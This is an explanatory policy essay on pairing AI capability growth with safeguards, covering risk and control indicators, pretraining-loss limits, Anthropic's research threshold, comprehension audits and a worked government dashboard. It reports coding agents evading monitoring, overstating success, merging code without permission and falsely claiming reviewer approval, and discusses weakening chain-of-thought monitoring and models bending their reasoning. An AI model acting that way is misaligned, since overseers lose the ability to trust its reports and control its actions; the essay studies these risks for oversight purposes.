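Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that *d* was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The table uses the midpoint of each lag range, and assumes that closed models can complete 40-hour attacks and that existing defences stop attacks of up to 15 hours.

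| Lag | What open models can do | What defences can stop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12.3 hours | 15 hours | +2.7 hours |
| 5.5 months | 17.8 hours | 15 hours | −2.8 hours |

Preparedness is 15 hours in both rows, so an index of preparedness alone would show no change, even though the country has gone from having enough protection to too little.

The calculation assumes steady progress, but progress may be uneven. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't show how soon open models will match them. At a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would match them between August and November 2026, so testers can check whether the buffer held.

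The lag also overstates the time available when criminals can get past a closed model's safeguards. FAR.AI found that some closed models' safeguards are cheap to break, so the time to prepare for anything those models can do may already have run out. A dashboard should measure the time from when a capability first appears until either an open model matches it or the safeguards on a closed model that has it are cheap to break, whichever comes first. It should also show how many months hospitals, utilities and other likely targets take to install a repair.

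## Limits that tie capability growth to safeguards

A dashboard can show that criminals will get a new ability before hospitals are ready for it, but it doesn't require anyone to act. A rule such as "do not pass this level of capability until that safeguard is in place" uses the same pair of indicators to create an obligation. Bank regulators have a similar tool in the buffer formula, which links the size of a credit gap to the amount of extra capital required. AI companies have written such rules for themselves since 2023. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about what a shared rule should measure.

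### Key risk and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, draws on aviation and nuclear power to set out the general form of these rules. A developer first needs a risk tolerance, the most risk that society is willing to accept. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, such as the share of misuse attempts they block. If the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the developer must bring the control indicator up to its own threshold. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

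Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to attack hospitals with a certain model, and society will tolerate 20 successes. The risk indicator *k* is the share of realistic test attacks that the model can complete, and the control indicator *c* is the share of attempts that the safeguards block. About 1,000 × *k* × (1 − *c*) attacks will succeed, so the rule is

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{20}{1000\,k}$$

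| Test attacks completed (*k*) | Attempts to block if 20 successes are tolerable | Attempts to block if 10 are tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 40% | 95% | 97.5% |

If the model's success rate doubles, the safeguards must let through half as many attempts to keep the number of successes the same. If the best safeguards available block 90 per cent of attempts, a company that accepts 20 successes in 1,000 attempts has to keep the model's success rate at or below 20 per cent. Campos and colleagues think developers usually have few safeguards to choose from for the gravest AI risks, so capability is the main thing they can adjust.

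A company that releases the 40 per cent model with 90 per cent safeguards has accepted 40 successful attacks a year, even if nobody there has calculated the number. Campos and colleagues complain that no AI developer states its risk tolerance in this way. Outsiders therefore can't see how much risk a company has accepted, and that risk can gradually rise if models' capabilities grow faster than their safeguards improve.

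The least certain number in the example is the 1,000 attempts, which is a guess. If the true figure is 2,000, every result is wrong by a factor of two. Campos and colleagues would ask panels of experts to make such estimates. A panel might judge, for example, which test task a model must complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rises by 10 percentage points.

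Strict control values also take many tests to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that safeguards block at least 80 per cent of attempts, testers need to see them block 14 attempts in a row. For 97.5 per cent, they need to see 119. Real attackers will also try things that the testers didn't.

None of the tolerances or thresholds depends on the finished model, so a developer can set them before the final training run. Doing so seems the best protection against self-deception, because a developer that picks its threshold after seeing the test score can always pick one it hasn't reached.

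### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

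$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens has a loss of 0.77, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e<sup>L</sup>*, where *L* is the loss, and it is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as unsure. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to about 2.5 tokens and a loss of 0.7 to about 2.

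### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for loss as a measure that developers could share. He published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

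*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow.

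His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, had already reported in September that OpenAI could rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. He said this was partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Loss is therefore a good indicator to pair with this safeguard, because as loss falls, models can do more of their thinking without writing anything the monitor could read.

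Loss has also stayed informative while benchmarks saturated, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and so before anyone uses the model. It reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Cotra called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

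The pace of progress determines how long such a limit would delay developers. Suppose loss stands at 0.80, the limit is 0.70 and a better monitor takes a year to build. If loss falls at the current rate of 0.156 a year, developers reach the limit in just under eight months and must wait about four more for the monitor. At the old rate, they would have reached the limit after four and a half years, long after the monitor was finished. Developers would also have to measure often, because at the current rate loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks.

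The milestone needs a number as much as the limit does. "A successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring could be any new tool, including a poor one. The milestone could instead require a developer to show that its monitors catch, say, 190 of 200 acts of sabotage that testers planted among ordinary work. That would make the milestone a key control indicator and leave companies less room to disagree about whether they had reached it.

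### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table gives his examples as *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises them. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

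| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's longer series has the same weakness. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

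This objection is strongest for 2023 to 2025, when a limit on loss alone could have allowed every capability gain. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026, so loss now reflects more of the progress than it did then.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies can alter the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A company subject to a limit would want its model's loss to look high. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's measured loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberately raising it on a known set of text would be trivial. An outside tester would therefore need text the company has never seen and enough access to check how the company trained the model.

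The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Pachocki's September essay supports Kaplan on this point. Pachocki wrote that a model whose thinking looks well-behaved can, after enough training on very hard goals, learn to bend that thinking to reach them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. All of that progress would then arrive at once when the limit lifted.

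*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to capability research of any kind. In their illustration, the share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Companies would log every computing job, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen admit that nobody can define capability research precisely. The limit would slow both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it isn't tied to any safeguard unless someone also decides what would allow the share to rise again.

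### Comparing two companies' loss

Pachocki's limits would have to mean the same thing at every company, but raw loss figures aren't comparable between companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If the first company cuts the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the second cuts it into 300, its loss is 0.75 per token. The second company would seem much closer to a limit of 0.70, although its model is no better.

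Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both companies 0.225, and OpenAI staff quickly said that such an adjustment would be easy. But each company also tests on its own code, and some code is more predictable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan considers the shapes of the two curves comparable, but not their heights. A common limit would require testing every company on the same text, held by someone they all trust not to leak it.

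Kaplan instead proposes tracking overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Since Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too, their positions are closer than the headlines suggested.

The ability to evade monitoring is probably the most useful of Kaplan's measures, because it tests a capability directly against the safeguard meant to contain it. Developers would still have to agree how to combine the measures. An average would let a modest score on one measure offset a dangerous score on another. If crossing any one limit is enough to stop development, companies gain nothing by moving their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

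### Who can say how much is too much

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits acceptable risk numerically, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. For AI, Campos and colleagues illustrate how to phrase a risk tolerance with a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A society that accepted this risk would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one such event within ten years. Some people would find that reasonable and others appalling, and measuring the model could not resolve their disagreement.

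The OECD has consulted experts and the public on risk thresholds for AI. Its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a later discussion, held with the UK AI Security Institute, that included people from nuclear power, aviation and AI companies. Some participants doubted that AI could copy the older industries' approach to thresholds, because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. The organisers did not settle what should happen when a threshold is crossed.

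Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures on automated research, including Anthropic's three measurements of its own operations. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) reviewed these figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Neither company had proposed a value at which any of them would trigger a limit. If AI leads 26 per cent of research work this year and 60 per cent next year, no limit proposed with these figures would require a response.

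Part of the reason is that a limit set at an exact value may not track the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said of automated research that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. The history of Anthropic's threshold supports this.

### Anthropic's research threshold

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy linking capability levels to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and for automated research.

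A model can meet the last of these by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
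- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In the policy's example, computing and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, so effective computing grows ninefold. Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. Doubling the rate of progress is a much bigger change than doubling researchers' productivity. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, twice the labour with the same computing would speed up progress by only about 46 per cent.

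Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Readers of the February version could not tell whether it meant doubled progress or doubled productivity, so Anthropic clarified the wording in April. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors keep the overall pace flat, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway growth, but AI would be doing much more of the research in such cases, so the need for oversight could rise sharply without the threshold being crossed.

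An earlier version of the policy required a model's effective computing to stay a factor of six below a threshold, as a safety buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to set a precise distance. If effective computing grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If it grows 81-fold, the buffer lasts about five.

### A threshold met in advance

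On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the research threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this finding on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on its existing models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes that model's abilities and risks, is dated the previous day. In it, Anthropic says it does not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

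Anthropic had good reason to act on a forecast, because by the time faster progress appears in test results, the research behind it is already finished. In an October filing, the company warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and in another a week later it added that this had already happened.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment of the company's research. In this case the company used its discretion to declare a crossing early. A less cautious company with the same rule could say it expects no acceleration, and outsiders could not prove it wrong.

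### Who decides and what a crossing requires

Anthropic's staff make the measurements and draft its risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, decide whether the safeguards are adequate and what to do with the model. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers posing similar risks. Campos and colleagues would let regulators with a democratic mandate set the acceptable level of risk, and would have independent internal auditors challenge the company's decisions. Pachocki has suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

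At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. In those commitments, "highly capable" describes a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold.

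| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

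The table has no row for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow in practice. That is fair, but it means that no single company's threshold can replace a common limit.

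November's announcement also leaves the consequences unclear, because the commitments in the table apply to particular models and Anthropic has met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule based on comprehension audits, which test whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. The rule doesn't require a capability value. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. The team must understand every key aspect between them, but no one person has to know everything.

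If the team fails, it stops developing that work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit's permission to release anything is suspended, and it must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal. A failure of protection triggers these limits in the same way however fast capabilities grow.

Audits of a sample catch widespread ignorance more easily than rare lapses. If nobody properly understands 10 per cent of a company's projects, audits of 20 randomly chosen projects have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 2 per cent, the chance is 33 per cent.

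Bodkin and colleagues set the pass mark for audits with current science in mind. Teams must thoroughly understand their designs and methods, but they don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because hardly anyone in the industry can. A team could therefore pass every audit without knowing why its model behaves as it does. Pachocki wants developers to understand this better, among other things, before they cross the first limit.

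## A small paired dashboard worked through with numbers

Companies' rules cover only their own models, so a national government still has to decide when to expand the country's safeguards. That decision can depend heavily on how officials design their dashboard. Suppose a government can speed up software repair in hospitals and utilities, require more review of AI research, or limit what AI agents may do without a person's approval. Its dashboard has three pairs of indicators.

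| Pair | Growth | Protection or harm | Unit | Source | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Longest attack that AI completes 80% of the time | Longest staged attack that hospitals and utilities stop, by patching the flaw or expelling the intruder | Hours of expert work | Government AI testers and the cyber agency's drills | Quarterly, and after each major model |
| AI research | High-risk changes that AI makes to new models and their training | Changes that people can review effectively | Changes a month | AI companies, with checks by outside evaluators | Monthly, with quarterly tests of reviewers |
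| AI agents | Tasks in which agents can change live systems | Serious incidents | Number a month | Logs from companies that host agents, and compulsory incident reports | Monthly |

Values marked "illustrative" are inventions that keep the arithmetic simple.

### Cyberattacks and repair

AI gives defenders less time to respond. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) calls agents "an attack compression technology" because they reduce the time, skill and money an attack takes. Attackers were already getting faster. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites research from the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the average time intruders took to steal data fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024. A team that needed three days to expel an intruder would have beaten the average attacker in 2021 but not in 2024. AI agents probably explain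 little of the fall, because they could do little for most of that period. But in a simulation by the same company, agents completed a whole ransomware attack in about 25 minutes.

The best public source for the growth half is UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and the best models now succeed at nearly all of them. The illustrative values below go up to 72 hours, so they assume testers have built longer tasks. UK AISI also limits how much text a model can process per attempt, which keeps results comparable but understates what an attacker who let the model process more could do.

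The main flaw of this pair is that nobody yet measures both sides in the same way. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) found no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work. Staged attacks would provide one if testers rated them in expert hours, as the AI tasks are. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would be a start. Drills should also record how many days each hospital takes to install a repair, so officials can see where delays occur.

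Existing figures on response times are published too infrequently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) relies on an annual report by the security company Mandiant for data on how long intruders go unnoticed. If the length of the attacks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows almost sixfold between editions.

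### Automated research and review

If AI changes models faster than people can check the changes, faults can pass unnoticed into the next model. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on the workshop, concluded that the possibility justified preparing immediately. Globaïa lists Anthropic's published figures for the monthly share of research work led by AI, which were 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent from March to August 2026. An annual figure could have missed almost the entire rise.

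Public evidence on review comes mainly from open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations that work on AI. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent from early 2024 to mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 46 per cent of their earlier rate, and to 36 per cent for changes with signs of AI use. A dashboard that recorded only whether a review took place would not have shown this decline.

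Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so the government needs a direct test of reviewers. Chan and colleagues propose telling a model to sabotage research in a copy of the company's systems, then recording how many attempts the company's oversight catches. The illustrative dashboard counts a review as effective only if the team has caught at least 90 per cent of planted faults.

The weakness of this measure is that planted faults may be easier to notice than real ones. Evaluators should repeat the test every quarter, because Taylor and colleagues found that monitorability was weakening faster in some respects than they expected.

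### Agents and incidents

A fault can do damage in any task where an agent can change a live system. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent included severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2 per cent severe overstatement of success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Many such cases may harm nobody, but officials can use their rate as an early warning of a rise in serious incidents.

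Serious incidents are often discovered late, and their cause can be unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that investigators can rarely use reports of cyberattacks to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Someone investigating a deleted database has a similar problem if the company hosting the agent kept no logs. The government should therefore require logs and plot confirmed and suspected agent incidents separately.

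Tasks and incidents have no common unit. To calculate a margin, officials compare the number of incidents with the number that emergency teams can handle. The table converts all three margins into scores using

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{P}{2R}\right)$$

where *P* is what protection can handle and *R* is what present conditions require. A score of 0.5 means just enough protection, and 1 means at least twice as much as the country needs.

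| Pair (all values illustrative) | Required, January | Protection, January | Score | Required, June | Protection, June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, hours | 20 | 24 | 0.6 | 40 | 72 | 0.9 |
| AI research, changes a month | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 0.8 |
| AI agents, incidents a month | 100 | 120 | 0.6 | 300 | 120 | 0.2 |

The number of tasks that agents carried out with access to live systems grew from 10 million to 40 million over the same months (illustrative figures), so incidents per task fell even as the country lost its safety margin.

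### Twelve months to install a safeguard

The cyber pair has the highest score in June, but its margin will not last long. Defences can stop 72-hour attacks, and AI can complete 40-hour ones. If the defences stay the same, the time left depends on how long the AI figure takes to double. The table uses two estimates for cyber tasks from UK AISI and two for METR's broader set of mainly software tasks. METR measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put the latest figure at 3.6 months.

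| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 12 months | Time until AI completes 72-hour attacks (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 10.1-fold | 3.1 months |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI, February 2026 | 5.9-fold | 4.0 months |
| 7 months | METR, 2019–2025 | 3.3-fold | 5.9 months |
| 8 months | UK AISI, November 2025 | 2.8-fold | 6.8 months |

A safeguard that takes 12 months to put in place would arrive five to nine months late across these growth rates. If officials designed it for June's 40-hour attacks, AI could complete attacks of about 130 hours by the time it was in place if the doubling time were seven months, or about 400 hours if it were 3.6 months. To have a full year's margin, the country would need defences that could stop attacks 3.3 times as long as those AI can already complete at the seven-month doubling time, or 10 times as long at the 3.6-month one.

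Laws can take much longer than a year. The EU finalised its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, in 2024. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), one of the Act's articles became binding in September 2026, but the Act applies in full only from December 2027 and never treats AI as a tool for attackers. If attack length doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in three years.

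Cutting installation time from 12 months to 6 gains six months however fast attack length grows. If attack length doubles every 3.6 months, existing defences would have to stop attacks 3.2 times as long as those they can stop now to gain the same time. A government can shorten installation by training staff, signing contracts and passing the necessary laws before it needs the safeguard.

### An average that rises while one pair fails

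A minister who wants a single figure could get opposite messages from the same three scores.

| Aggregation rule (illustrative scores) | January: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | June: 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.63 | Up |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.52 | Down |
| Lowest value | 0.60 | 0.20 | Down |

The arithmetic mean rises because gains of 0.3 and 0.2 together exceed a loss of 0.4, although emergency teams can handle only 40 per cent of June's serious incidents.

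Because equal weights are only one choice, the next table varies the weight on the agents pair and splits the rest equally between the other two pairs. This is a simple case of the sensitivity analysis that the OECD recommends.

| Weight on agents | Arithmetic mean, June (illustrative) | Geometric mean, June (illustrative) | Change from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.64 | Both rise |
| 33% | 0.63 | 0.52 | Arithmetic rises, geometric falls |
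| 40% | 0.59 | 0.48 | Both fall |

The arithmetic mean switches from rising to falling when the weight on agents reaches 38 per cent, five points above equal weighting, and the geometric mean switches at 24 per cent. If all combinations of the three weights are equally plausible, the arithmetic mean rises in 62 per cent of them and the geometric mean in 42 per cent. A government could therefore announce either an improvement or a decline without using an obviously unreasonable weight.

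With equal weights, the arithmetic mean rises if the true agents score is above 0.1, and the geometric mean rises if it is above 0.3. If errors in the data mean that officials know only that the score is between 0.05 and 0.35, they can't tell whether either mean rises. They can still tell that the country has too little protection against agent incidents, because the whole range is below 0.5.

### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

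Ministers also need to know how much danger justifies acting. Suppose, for illustration, that limiting agents' permissions would cost businesses $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a major failure were coming. If the government imposes the limits but no failure is coming, the false alarm costs $1 billion. If it does nothing and the failure happens, the miss costs $9 billion, which is the $10 billion of avoidable damage minus the $1 billion saved by not acting.

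Let *p* be the probability of the failure without new limits, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false alarm costs $1 billion and a miss costs $9 billion, the threshold is 10 per cent. If the limits would prevent only $5 billion of damage, a miss would cost $4 billion and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, because a less effective safeguard needs stronger evidence of danger to justify its cost.

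The costs are also uncertain. If, for illustration, a false alarm could cost $1–2 billion and a miss $6–19 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent, to 2/(2 + 6), or 25 per cent. Below 5 per cent, none of these cost estimates justifies the limits, and above 25 per cent all of them do. In between, whether the limits are justified depends on costs that officials still dispute.

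If officials can agree how likely each cost is, they can average the costs and return to a single threshold. If the low and high values are equally likely, the average costs are 1.5 and 12.5, so the threshold is about 11 per cent. If officials cannot agree, they can look for a cheaper step to take inside the band. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing the legal limits in advance costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the failure came. Preparation is then worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 5 per cent, even if ministers are still arguing about whether to impose the limits.

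The rule uses a probability, but a margin score isn't one. Because there is no record of past AI crises, a panel of experts would have to estimate the chance of serious harm over the next year. Suppose its estimates are 30 per cent for agents, 12 per cent for cyberattacks and 4 per cent for AI research, and the same band applies to all three. The government should then limit agents' permissions and prepare stronger cyber defences, even though the arithmetic mean of the scores has risen.

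The rule becomes hard to use for the worst harms. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and no panel can reliably distinguish a chance of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent. That is another argument for permanent protection, like the standing capital buffer for banks.

### Ranges, gaps and revisions

Every value on the dashboard should have a range. Epoch AI, for example, gave Gemini 3 Pro a capability score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Ranges let readers see when measurement improves. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the chart should show an arrow pointing up from the highest value testers can measure reliably, because nobody knows the upper limit.

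Missing data should appear as a gap, with the reason beside it. If the companies hosting agents stopped reporting in June and officials averaged the other two scores, the result would rise from 0.63 to 0.85, so withholding bad news would have improved the country's figures. The reason matters because a late report, a redaction and a measurement that nobody has attempted call for different responses. Globaïa notes, for instance, that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it.

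Old data need a date so that a careful reader won't mistake the end of a plotted line for a halt in progress. In December 2026, Globaïa's chart of time horizons still ended at about 17 hours, but it gave 7 April as the date of its data.

Officials should keep earlier estimates visible when they revise them. UK AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. A planner using the earlier figure would have expected 2.8-fold growth in a year instead of 5.9-fold. The revision history should include both figures, their dates and the reason for the change. It should also record when a whole series is replaced. In November 2026 Globaïa changed the index behind its main capability chart because the old index's latest version had rescored only the newest models, and it explains the change below the chart.

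### A response for each band

Each band needs a response and a named person responsible for it, or ministers can watch an indicator cross a line and do nothing.

| Chance of serious harm within a year (illustrative) | Response | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Keep standing safeguards and repeat the drills | Head of the agency responsible for the pair | Next quarter |
| 5–25% | Train staff, sign contracts and draft legal limits | Minister responsible for the pair | 30 days |
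| Above 25% | Expand the safeguard or explain to parliament why not | Prime minister | 7 days |
| No current estimate | Order the missing data and prepare as for 5–25% | Head of the AI regulator | 14 days |

The government should also decide in advance what to do when the threshold for action falls within an estimated range. If the panel puts the chance of harm at 15 to 35 per cent, ministers who dislike the expensive response will quote the lower figure. One reasonable rule is to use the top of the range for irreversible harm and the central estimate for everything else.

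It also needs a rule for when to end a response. For example, it could keep its limits on agents until the estimate has stayed in a lower band for two quarters and tests show that the agents already in use make fewer serious errors.
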